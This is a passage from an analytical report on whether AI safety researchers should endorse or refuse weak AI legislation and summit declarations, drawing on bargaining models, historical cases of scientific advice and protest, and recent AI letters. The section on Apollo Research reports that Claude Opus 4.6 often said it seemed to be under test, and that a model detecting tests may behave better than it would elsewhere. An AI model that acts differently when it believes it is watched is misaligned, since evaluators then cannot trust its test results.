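Threats work better when the sponsor is unsure what a critic would accept. To adapt Cameron and McCarty's numerical example to a bill that overrides state laws, let 0 be no bill and 1 be the broad pre-emption the sponsor wants. A strict critic prefers 0.25 but will accept up to 0.5, while a mild critic prefers 0.6 but will accept 1. If the sponsor can make only one offer, it offers 1 when the critic is more likely to be mild, and 0.5 otherwise.

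If the sponsor can make a second offer, the mild critic has a reason to reject an offer of 1 to appear strict. When refusing would bring the offer down to 0.5, the mild critic gains by refusing if the chance that talks collapse is below 60%. So refusing is safer when a bill is likely to come back. Cameron and McCarty expect important bills to return more often after a veto. They also expect presidents to veto fewer important bills near the end of a session, when there is less to gain from looking tough.

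Some evidence suggests that vetoes win concessions. *Cameron*, a set of online notes on Charles Cameron's research, reports that Congress conceded something in 80% of the bills it passed again after a veto. That figure excludes vetoed bills that Congress never passed again.

The gains from refusing can also carry over to other bills. McCarty (1997), in *Presidential Reputation and the Veto*, modelled a president who rejects one bill to get better offers on later ones. Legislators can foresee this, so they may make more generous offers early in a presidency. Similarly, an organisation that expects to judge AI bills for ten years has more reason to protect a reputation for firmness than a researcher asked for a single quotation.

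Researchers who copy the president by pretending that a useful bill is worse than nothing mislead the legislators who asked for their expert judgement. They can also gain a reputation for being too firm to bargain with. In these models, a president who would reject every bill that Congress prefers to the status quo gets no concessions, because Congress is unwilling to offer anything the president would accept. A group that will accept only a halt is in much the same position with a sponsor who will never propose one.

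#### Bargaining without a veto

Researchers can't veto anything, so the model in Blumenthal's *Policymaking under Influence* (2023) is closer to their situation. A politician proposes a policy, and an outsider can spend resources to raise or lower its chances. The politician sometimes changes the proposal to win support or avoid opposition, and sometimes goes ahead regardless.

An invented example shows how much a researcher might get. On a scale where 0 is no law and 100 is the law the researcher wants, the sponsor prefers a law of strength 50, which has a 50% chance of passing without the researcher's help and a 60% chance with it. Helping is therefore worth 5 points to the researcher (a tenth of 50). If the drawbacks of helping amount to less than 5 points, the researcher will help anyway, and the sponsor has no reason to change the bill. If they amount to between 5 and about 5.8 points,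 the sponsor strengthens the bill just enough to make helping worthwhile, to 58 at most. If they are larger than that, the sponsor proceeds without the researcher's help.

Refusing therefore gains little unless endorsing has a real downside for the researcher and would help the sponsor a lot. If the researcher's help raised the bill's chances from 50% to 90%, the sponsor would go as high as 72. The downside might be lost time, lost allies, or false assurance that hurts a stronger law's chances. A researcher who believes false assurance would hurt those chances can say "I will support this bill if you add outside audits" without bluffing.

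Blumenthal also found that an outsider can lose by becoming a more effective or determined opponent. If satisfying the outsider would take too large a concession, the politician proposes the original policy instead. The two sides may then have a fight that a milder critic would have avoided.

An endorsement is worth more to a sponsor if other people rely on it. Grossman and Helpman's *Competing for Endorsements* treats endorsements as a simple way for well-informed leaders to tell less-informed members where their interests lie. It shows that politicians may compete for endorsements through the policies they offer. By this reasoning, a group that endorses everything tells its members nothing and gives sponsors no reason to compete for its endorsement.

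Visible resources also make threats more believable. *Influence by Intimidation*, a study of business lobbying, argues that regulators judge a company's threat by the company's commitment to lobbying. It presents evidence that such threats can stop regulators from developing a rule or lead them to withdraw a published one. A campaign group with staff and an advertising budget can make such threats, but a professor acting alone usually can't.

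Some sponsors may want the measure to be weak. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) argues that leaders seeking re-election tend to negotiate treaties that a later government may or may not obey, because this gives voters a reason to prefer the incumbent. If an AI summit declaration is vague for a similar reason, one more researcher's objection probably won't make it binding.

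### Whether waiting has improved the offers

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argued before the 2026 midterm elections that safety advocates should bargain soon because their power was about to shrink. He expected groups concerned with jobs and child safety to dominate the debate as the public came to care more about AI. Those groups would help defeat a moratorium on state laws, but had little reason to fight for clauses about catastrophic risk, which industry-funded campaign groups could then defeat one at a time. He proposed accepting fairly broad pre-emption in exchange for strong federal safety rules that included at least some testing of models before release or some regulation of the companies themselves.

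He also thought the bargaining should start in private, since a public offer would make safety advocates look desperate and lose them allies if the deal collapsed. Some organisations could voice "mild alibi reservations" while quietly telling legislators they would not fight the bill. That may be good tactics, but it would mislead anyone who took the reservations seriously.

Leicht writes in *The Night Before Preemption* that supporters of pre-emption were running out of time to act, while safety advocates thought they could wait. Judged by the terms of the bills, waiting has worked out well so far. The sponsors of the June draft narrowed its pre-emption in July, and by December none of the three main bills pre-empted stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

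It probably helped that critics had said in June which changes would end their opposition. Bullock, for example, had predicted that most of the AI safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly limited pre-emption to matching state rules. If critics meet each concession with a new demand, sponsors have less reason to make another.

A bill with better terms may still be less likely to become law. The December version of FRONTIER lacks the formal backing of Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July bill. If *v* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while *w* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, their product stays at 0.03 and the weak bill is worth no more than before. Leicht may have been wrong about which terms were available but could still be right that a bill offering less to the other side won't pass.

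### Colleagues, time and deadlines

Researchers who know the same facts and share the same worries often make the same decision, so it makes sense to consider what would happen if they all signed or all refused. If the effects of their decisions add up, the threshold hardly changes, but they may not add up. Once ten famous people support a bill, an eleventh may add almost nothing to *w*, while a well-argued refusal could still draw attention to the bill's gaps. That favours refusing, until so many people reason this way that the bill loses the support it needed.

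Time matters more when someone campaigns for a measure than when they only sign an endorsement. At *v* = 0.3, with *s* = 0.10 and *w* = 0.60, adding a percentage point to *s* is worth about three times as much as adding one to *w*. A month is therefore better spent on the strong measure if it would raise *s* by more than a third as much as a month on the weak measure would raise *w*. At *v* = 0.1, a tenth as much is enough. So someone who spends a year campaigning for a disclosure law may be making a mistake even if the law is good.

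Public refusal also takes time to write and defend, so this isn't an argument for it. If endorsing and refusing would both have a tiny effect, a busy researcher can reasonably abstain. Organisations have larger sums of money to consider. Leicht thought that safety groups and their opponents were both about to waste money on attack advertisements, and that a deal would free that money for other work. That is a benefit of compromise, but a group should count it only if its opponents would stop spending.

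Short timelines usually favour measures that can start soon. Suppose that a strong measure, when it passes, comes too late half the time. The useful values of *s* are then 0.05 for endorsing and 0.06 for refusing, and the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.1. This assumes the weak measure arrives on time. If it would also come too late half the time, the threshold for its full value goes back to 0.2. Even a popular bill can take most of a year to get through Congress, and officials then need months to hire staff and write rules.

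The model also leaves out the weak measure's benefits before a stronger one replaces it. If a strong law is likely but ten years away, the benefits during those years could be most of the weak law's value, and they are a reason to endorse it.

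## Evidence on influence from inside and outside

Whether a refusal achieves anything depends partly on whether the researcher is an insider or an outsider. An insider has access to decision-makers, perhaps as an adviser or employee, and tries to persuade them privately, while an outsider tries to influence them through public pressure. The physicists von Hippel and Primack (1972) used the terms in much this way when they studied American scientists' attempts to change federal policy. They noted that the same person can play both roles at different times.

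Endorsing a weak measure may help a researcher gain or keep access, and refusing in public may end it. So it would help to know whether insiders or outsiders have had more effect on policy. Most of the evidence comes from American history, studies of lobbying and research on protest movements, and hardly any of it concerns AI.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two things people can do when an organisation disappoints them. They can leave (*exit*) or stay and complain (*voice*). For example, a member of an AI company's advisory board can resign or argue at meetings.

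A credible option to leave makes voice stronger. A well-known adviser with other job offers can threaten to resign unless something changes, which is hard for an adviser with nowhere else to go. But if leaving is too easy, people leave instead of arguing, and those who care most about quality often leave first. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railways, which gave poor service even though trucks competed with them. The customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and the railways could ignore the lost revenue because the government covered their losses. He saw the same danger in state schools. Once the parents who complain most have moved their children to private schools, officials may feel less pressure to improve the state schools.

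Loyalty makes people slower to leave an organization, so critics stay long enough to complain. It strengthens their influence only if they might still leave eventually. A board member who would stay whatever the company did can't credibly threaten to resign.

Suppose the five board members most worried about loss of control resign quietly, one at a time. The company loses little, and those who complained least remain. If the same five say they will leave together and publish their reasons unless the company hires outside auditors, the threat of exit strengthens their voice. Hirschman never gave a formula for the right mix of exit and voice, and critics have long faulted him for that. He also came to think that exit need not weaken voice. In East Germany in 1989, mass emigration and street protests grew together, and the regime collapsed within months.

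Leaving works differently when it doesn't let people escape the harm. A parent who moves a child to another school gets away from the bad teaching, but an official who resigns over a reckless war still lives in the country that is fighting it. A researcher who quits an AI company is likewise still exposed to any harm it causes. Hirschman noticed that people in this position often feel they must stay to prevent the worst, and that the feeling gets stronger as the organisation gets worse. He didn't think this was always foolish, and he even saw some use for "spinelessness" among officials of dangerous governments if it meant that a few sensible people were still there in a crisis.

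### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist, worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966 and watched colleagues reason this way about Vietnam. He called it the "effectiveness" trap in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968). An official's main asset was a reputation for effectiveness, which he would lose by opposing his superiors too often. So officials kept quiet about the current decision to have influence over later ones, and when the later ones came, they had the same reason to keep quiet. Thomson saw this even in rich and famous men whose place in history was secure.

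Doubters who did speak up often lost influence in another way. George Ball, a senior State Department official, became the administration's devil's advocate, and his colleagues regularly invited him to argue against escalation. The escalation continued, but Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given him a fair hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman, who discussed Thomson's article in his book, thought that official dissenters lose power because their arguments are predictable and because they have in effect given up the threat to resign.

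The administration also used its doubters to calm the public. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had serious doubts, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, answering critics' letters and meeting angry clergymen and academics. Officials thought a doubter was the best person to reassure other doubters. For the same reason, an AI company could find a researcher known for worrying about human extinction useful for talking to a worried senator.

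Thomson was careful not to claim that Ball should have left. He acknowledged that the war might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner.

Science advisers faced a similar choice. *The Advisor's Dilemma* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes a group of prominent scientists who wrote a secret report in 1966 arguing that the bombing of North Vietnam was ineffective. The government continued the bombing but adopted part of the scientists' alternative, an electronic barrier to block supplies, which grew into a much larger military programme. One of the group's leaders later resigned from all his government posts and told Primack and von Hippel, "I was a dupe."

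They thought that advisers systematically overestimate what they will achieve by staying. People in politics often have to cut their hopes tenfold once a fight begins and they see how hard it is to change anything. An adviser who is thinking of going public has already made that correction for the present issue, but not for future ones. Suppose she thinks she has a 5% chance of changing a decision by speaking out, which would end her access, and a 20% chance of winning the next argument in private if she stays silent. If the two decisions matter equally, silence looks four times better. But if the 20% estimate is ten times too high, her real chance is 2%, and she should speak out.

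Primack and von Hippel admitted that a departing adviser's replacement may be a yes-man. They also thought that an insider who signs one petition and then goes back to normal work will probably only annoy the officials. That is a reason for a researcher with access to refuse rarely, and to follow a refusal with months of work.

### The atomic scientists and the May–Johnson bill

As early as October 1945, scientists disagreed over whether to back an inadequate law. The War Department had drafted an atomic energy bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, and President Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. The bill would have created a commission with sweeping powers over nuclear research, let military officers hold its top posts, and exposed scientists who shared information to heavy penalties. Although the bill was strict, many scientists thought it would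 fail to prevent an arms race, the danger they cared about most, because it treated atomic energy as a military secret.

Some of the most eminent scientists endorsed the bill anyway. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) reports that Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence signed a letter urging its rapid passage. Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, later explained in the letter *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* that he had endorsed the bill "as an interim means" of acting without delay. His support was conditional in that he stated the bill's limits. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* reported that he backed it halfheartedly and insisted that its total control should not be the "pattern for the future".

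Younger scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos refused to endorse the bill. May had allowed only one day of hearings, and most witnesses supported it. The scientists sent representatives to Washington, and within a month they had a small volunteer-run office and a new organisation, the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they won a second day of hearings and gained the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation. Truman withdrew his support after an aide listed the bill's faults.

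Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement on 20 December, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists who refused to endorse the first bill got a better law about ten months after Truman had asked for the first one, and the delay mattered less than Oppenheimer had feared.

The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that last-minute changes added harsh punishments for distributing nuclear secrets, including death for the worst offences. Public attention had helped defeat the first bill but was less help with the clauses of the second. According to von Hippel, the scientists' influence faded quickly once the public lost interest and the scientists went back to research and teaching.

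The campaign also had unusual advantages. Its members had just helped build the atomic bomb, so congressmen and journalists were eager to meet them. It also relied on inside work by the physicist Edward Condon, who had objected to the single day of hearings and who advised McMahon's committee. The nearest AI parallel is the Great American AI Act of June 2026. Its sponsors narrowed it after safety groups refused to support it, but Congress has not passed any version.

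### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic passenger aircraft. By 1969 the design had grown far heavier and louder than planned, and President Nixon ordered two expert reviews. Both were unfavourable, and one, from a panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended that the government end its support. Nixon approved the project anyway, and his administration tried to keep the reviews confidential.

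*The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, shows that most of the advisers said nothing in public afterwards. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, had written in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise the aircraft. A year later he defended the president's decision, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier."

The most effective opponent, William Shurcliff, had no inside information. He worked at a physics laboratory in Massachusetts, and in 1967 he founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran from home on evenings and weekends. He sent out press releases and maps of the areas that would hear the booms, and wrote a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies. The league grew to about 4,000 members.

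Garwin was an insider and an outsider at the same time. When congressional committees invited him to testify, he gave his own criticisms and based them on public sources, so he didn't have to reveal his secret report. His most quoted remark was that the aircraft would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once.

Congress had funded the project by large margins in 1969. In 1970 the House approved the money by only 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. The project ended in 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

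The experts' reports did not achieve this alone. A congressman had forced the release of one set of review documents before the 1969 vote, but they had almost no effect. They became useful after the environmental movement made the aircraft a national issue. Primack and von Hippel concluded that, even then, Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities for the money.

### Missile defence

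In 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, made a last attempt to stop President Johnson from ordering defences against nuclear missiles. He brought in every past and present presidential science adviser and director of defence research. All but one told Johnson not to go ahead. An election was coming, and Richard Nixon was accusing Johnson of leaving the country undefended. Johnson approved a limited system, supposedly to defend against Chinese missiles.

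McNamara had to announce the decision. In his speech he named these advisers and correctly reported that they opposed a large system against Soviet missiles. He did not mention, as *Advice and Dissent* points out, that all but one of them also opposed the system he was announcing. The public therefore heard their names in a speech defending a decision they had privately advised against. An AI researcher who comments privately on a company's safety policy runs the same risk, and can reduce it by agreeing beforehand on how the company may describe the advice.

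Several of the defeated advisers then went public. In March 1968 Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could fool the system with decoys. By then people in the suburbs of large cities were furious that the government planned to station nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. After Nixon became president, he moved the sites away from the cities, but in 1969 the Senate approved the money only after the vice-president broke a tie. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and a later protocol limited the United States and the Soviet Union to one site each. Von Hippel partly credits years of private discussions between American and Soviet scientists for the Soviet agreement, so inside work contributed to this result as well.

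Suburban residents worried mostly that a warhead might explode by accident, which von Hippel and Primack say most experts considered a minor issue. The scientists' main arguments, about decoys and an arms race, reached a large audience only because people were already upset about something else. AI researchers may find that voters care more about chatbots' effects on children, or about jobs, than about loss of control. They can join a coalition formed around those concerns without pretending that its main worry is also theirs.

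### What lobbying studies add

Historians pick their cases, so studies that sample many issues are also useful. In *Lobbying strategies and success*, De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) asked whether interest groups did better by contacting officials directly or by appealing to the public. They examined 78 European Union policy proposals, using media coverage and more than 200 interviews with people who had worked on the proposals.

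Neither inside nor outside lobbying was better in general. Outside lobbying succeeded when the lobbyist's position had popular support in the media debate, and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition with other organised groups. This suggests that a lone professor who publicly rejects a disclosure law for reasons journalists find strange should expect to have little influence. The same refusal could have more influence if it came from twenty organisations when most commentators already wanted stricter rules.

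Success in a study of this kind means that lobbyists got the policy they wanted. That doesn't prove their lobbying caused the outcome, since a group with a popular position might have won anyway.

Most attempts to change policy fail, whatever the route. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), and on nearly 60% of them, policy was the same four years later. So if a researcher refuses to back a bill and nothing better follows, that is only weak evidence that an endorsement would have helped. Where policy did change, large changes were more common than small ones. This is slight evidence against the view that strong AI laws will develop through modest steps, although the study covered every kind of policy, most of it very different from AI.

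### Radical tactics and radical demands

Outsiders can also affect how people see insiders. This radical flank effect can be positive, if a movement's moderates look reasonable beside its more demanding wing, or negative, if the whole movement looks extreme. The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in the 1980s, after finding that moderate American civil rights groups received much more outside money as militant groups became prominent in the 1960s.

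Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Their two online experiments, published in 2022, had 2,772 participants and covered animal rights and climate change respectively. Participants read about both groups. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the researchers separately varied how radical the other group's agenda and tactics were. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates then seemed less radical. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

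For a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The increase is small, and the study had no comparison group that missed the protests. A United Nations climate summit was also in the news that week and may have contributed to the rise.

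This research doesn't strongly support an argument people sometimes cite it for, that experts who reject weak AI laws help the experts who accept them. In the experiments, radical demands alone didn't help the moderates. A researcher who writes "I can't endorse this bill, because it lets companies build systems nobody can control" is making a radical demand, but by an ordinary tactic.

The best evidence that demands can matter is about their effect on public debate, not on support for an organisation. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied American news coverage of the campaign for universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, which the writer Bill McKibben helped to lead. The campaign's own proposal made limited progress, but as it entered the debate, previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention and came to look more legitimate. This was not a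 controlled experiment, so other events could have caused part of that shift.

If the same happens with AI, Senator Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence may have made it easier for other senators to propose approval before release. Nobody appears to have tested this. A researcher could do so with an inexpensive survey, by showing some respondents the proposed ban and then asking all of them whether they support approval before release.

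### Google's staff and Project Maven

Employees are insiders who can quickly become outsiders. In 2018 staff at Google learned that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage through Project Maven. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter that opened with the statement that Google "should not be in the business of war". About 4,000 people eventually signed, roughly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, and about a dozen people resigned.

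In June, about three months into the protest, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons.

This fits Hirschman's account well. Google was competing hard for a small number of skilled engineers, who could easily find other jobs, so it had reason to fear that more would leave. The signatories also had a specific demand that the company could afford to meet, since the contract was a tiny part of its revenue. OpenAI staff showed in November 2023 how strong such a threat can be. Over 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Sam Altman was back as chief executive within days. However, the employees were not demanding more safety, and some had a large financial interest in the outcome.

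The victory at Google did not last. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles, and two executives cited global competition for AI leadership. Anthropic gave a similar reason a year later for dropping its general promise to pause.

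Staff pressure therefore seems effective at stopping a particular contract but much less effective at binding a company for years. A petition puts pressure on a company only while its staff are angry and hard to replace. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, staff may become easier to replace, which would weaken their influence just as the decisions become more important.

### When each route has worked

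Private advice has worked best when the decision-maker wanted a technical answer and was not yet under much political pressure. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy declined to deploy missile defences after hearing from their science advisers. Johnson heard much the same advice in 1967, with an election coming, and rejected it. Similarly, an AI researcher may have real influence over how their company runs a safety test, but very little over whether it releases its main product on time.

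von Hippel and Primack found that outsiders usually succeeded when the danger threatened huge numbers of people personally. They also did better when the government had little invested in the policy. Around 1970, scientists in Colorado pointed out that an airliner could crash into the nerve gas the Army stored near Denver's airport. The Army first tried to reassure people, then planned to dump the gas in the ocean, and finally agreed to destroy it. It was an obsolete stockpile, so giving in was cheap. Fights over programmes worth billions of dollars lasted for years and needed large numbers of ordinary citizens. Rules that would delay frontier models belong with the expensive fights.

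These patterns come from an unrepresentative set of cases. When an adviser talks a president out of a bad idea, usually nobody hears about it. The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy* reports that George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, recalled in conversation that the early battles over military proposals took place entirely in secret. Historians can count only the battles that later became public. Staff at AI companies may likewise have prevented dangerous releases that outsiders will never learn of.

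Secrecy also protects insiders who achieve nothing, because they can say that things would have been worse without them and nobody can check. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* observes that officials tend to choose advisers whose politics resemble their own. An adviser whose recommendations the government often follows may therefore only be recommending what the government already meant to do.

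People forget outsiders' failures for a different reason: historians rarely write about campaigns that fail early. Von Hippel and Primack admitted that they could just as easily have listed cases in which scientists' protests had little effect. They thought most technical issues never interest the public. Outsiders who win may also have picked a cause that was about to become popular anyway. Shurcliff had campaigned for years before the environmental movement took up his issue, and someone equally skilled who chose a duller subject would be unknown today.

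Participants' accounts also need some discounting. Jerome Wiesner, another former presidential science adviser, told the *Crimson* that the public fight had held missile defence to "a modest waste of money", a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion. He may be right, but the larger figure is the cost of a system the government had not decided to build.

Researchers who advise AI companies or governments could collect better evidence of their influence with little effort. Before each important decision, they could write down what the organisation plans to do, what they will recommend and how likely they think the organisation is to change its plan. After a year or two, they could compare these notes with what happened. An adviser who expected to change five decisions and changed none would have good reason to try something else.

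## Declining to sign, dissenting and withdrawing

A researcher who has decided not to endorse a weak measure still has to choose how to refuse. The main options, from mildest to strongest, are:

1. Withholding a verdict: an expert who has examined something declines to judge it.
2. Declining to sign: an expert explains publicly why their name is missing.
3. Dissenting while taking part: a committee member or outside reviewer stays, and disagrees in public.
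4. Withdrawing: an expert leaves a board or process they had joined.

This order reflects how openly the expert breaks with the people who asked, and how much access they give up. It is a poor guide to how much each option achieves. Conditional support, such as Anthropic's "support if amended" letter on SB 1047, is milder than all four, as is a qualified welcome. For example, after world leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for limits on the race to superintelligence, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) but added that the urgency required practical solutions.

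### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, about two weeks of early access to Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. Anthropic described the outcome in the model's system card, its report on safety tests. Apollo's preliminary tests found no new examples of severe misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be undergoing a test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo thought it could learn little more without long further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment.

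Apollo did not criticise the model, and its decision was not evidence for or against the model's safety. Anthropic still released the model, but it reported Apollo's decision, so careful readers knew that some evidence was missing. If Apollo had written only that it found no new severe problems, the statement would have been true but quite misleading.

Readers can easily miss a withheld verdict. Someone who skims a list of outside testers may see Apollo's name and assume that the model passed. A company might prefer no verdict to a bad one, and give testers too little time to reach any. Testers can guard against both problems by agreeing with the company, before they start, on a minimum testing period and a sentence that it must print wherever it mentions them. A tester who runs out of time on several models in a row should publicly report that as a finding.

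### Yudkowsky and the pause letter

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, did not sign it. He explained in TIME that the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions, it would kill everyone. He thought learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would hardly help.

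Yet he also wrote that the pause would be better than no pause and that he respected the people who had signed, so he was refusing to endorse something he thought slightly good. His reason was close to what this report has called assurance. Friends had told him that people who first heard about the extinction risk often said that maybe nobody should build such systems. He thought those people deserved to hear how bad things were, and that nobody should tell them a six-month pause would fix it.

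His alternative was an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he thought governments should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike.

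No lab paused and no government adopted Yudkowsky's plan, but a reporter quoted his article at a White House briefing the next day, and people laughed. Much of the argument that followed was about the airstrikes, and within two days he had added two long clarifications, one denying that he had proposed using nuclear weapons first. He had been explicit about what his policy would involve because he thought honesty required it, but this gave critics an easier target than his reasons for not signing. Anyone who refuses a modest measure and proposes a drastic one should expect most of the coverage to be about the drastic proposal.

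Yudkowsky might reply that this was what he wanted people to discuss. But he had a magazine willing to print his reasons. A little-known researcher who leaves their name off a letter will go unnoticed unless they publish an explanation, and few people will read it.

### Why people signed a letter they disagreed with

Some people signed the pause letter despite liking it only slightly more than Yudkowsky did. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories about their motives. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

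Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

They signed the letter mainly to get attention. Some wanted to reach regulators, and the roboticist Alan Winfield expected regulators to matter far more than a thousand signatures. Others wanted the public to take the risks seriously. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would give companies a justification for being cautious. He believed it had slowed them down, though he admitted that nobody could know.

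Unlike Yudkowsky, the software researcher James Koppel signed the letter. Koppel also thought that nobody could safely build systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop. But he valued the letter for bringing many people together on common ground, and said he would do a lot to convince one more person to take the risks seriously. Both men wanted far more than a six-month pause, but they disagreed about whether a modest request would bring people closer to supporting a larger one or reassure them.

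Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. About three quarters of the people they wrote to did not reply. Most of the interviews took place in April and May 2023, when the letter was already famous and labs were plainly not pausing, so it was easy for interviewees to say they had never expected a pause.

Still, the interviews show that a signature reveals little about the signer's views. A legislator who counted the names would have overestimated support for the six-month pause, and Vardi's objections became public partly because two students asked him about them. Someone who signs a text despite serious disagreements can avoid misleading people by posting a short statement of them the same day.

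Declining to sign doesn't fully separate a researcher from a letter either. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote about Anthropic's scaling policy, thought the pause letter was deeply flawed and did not sign it, but was glad at first that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says he was wrong to be glad. He complains that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He also thinks it weakened a better statement that followed in May, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said later in 2023 that the letter had achieved more than he expected and that alarm about AI had gone from taboo to mainstream. Both could be right, since a letter can draw attention to an issue and also make it easier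 for opponents to caricature.

### The Paris declaration of February 2025

Governments are also asked to sign weak documents, and experts sometimes urge them to refuse. About a week before the AI Action Summit in Paris, someone leaked a draft of the declaration countries were due to sign. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments had agreed to work out thresholds for severe risks, aiming to have proposals ready for Paris. The draft had no thresholds and no plan for developing them.

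Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, said in Transformer's *Leaked* that the text consisted of platitudes. He thought signing it would not serve the interests of the new US administration, and that if so, Britain should "strongly consider also declining". Daniel Eth, an AI policy researcher, wrote that the United States should not sign if the text really did omit biological and chemical weapons and loss of control. Other critics did not ask anyone to refuse. One unnamed expert told Transformer that the text lacked a statement that governments intended to prepare for companies building human-level AI within a few years. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, also asked for stronger action but praised a proposed observatory for AI's energy use.

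The criticism did not change the text. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the final version was identical to the leaked one. Outsiders who first see a draft after dozens of governments have negotiated it can probably do no more than discourage signatures.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, which about sixty countries signed. Britain's explanation was fairly close to the critics' complaints: a spokesman said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. The American position was nearly the opposite. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz writes that the American delegation had demanded that the text leave out safety risks, then refused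 to sign because of its language about inclusivity.

Eth said he was proud of both countries. He had got the refusal he asked for, but the American government refused because it wanted even less discussion of safety. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), Tegmark blamed the declaration's weakness for the missing signatures, which fits the British explanation much better than the American one. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and no stronger declaration replaced the one it had rejected.

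French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a stronger agreement, the Paris Call, 21 months later, in November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. Only six countries signed. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, supported the agreement, while the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. The refusals of 2025 might have encouraged a more demanding text, but the AI break-ins of summer 2026 seem a more likely cause.

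Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the Paris Call. Unless Google gives a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it found the call too strict or too vague. The same problem arises when experts stay away from a summit, because they may dislike it for opposite reasons. After the Bletchley summit of 2023, the Dutch safety engineering scholar Roel Dobbe objected that it focused on speculative dangers from future systems. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called for the methods engineers already use in aviation and nuclear power, and for including people AI systems have already harmed. The Paris critics complained that the later summit ignored the dangers Dobbe considered speculative. If they had all stayed away without explanation, the organisers could not have known from their absence what to change.

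### Metzinger and the EU's ethics guidelines

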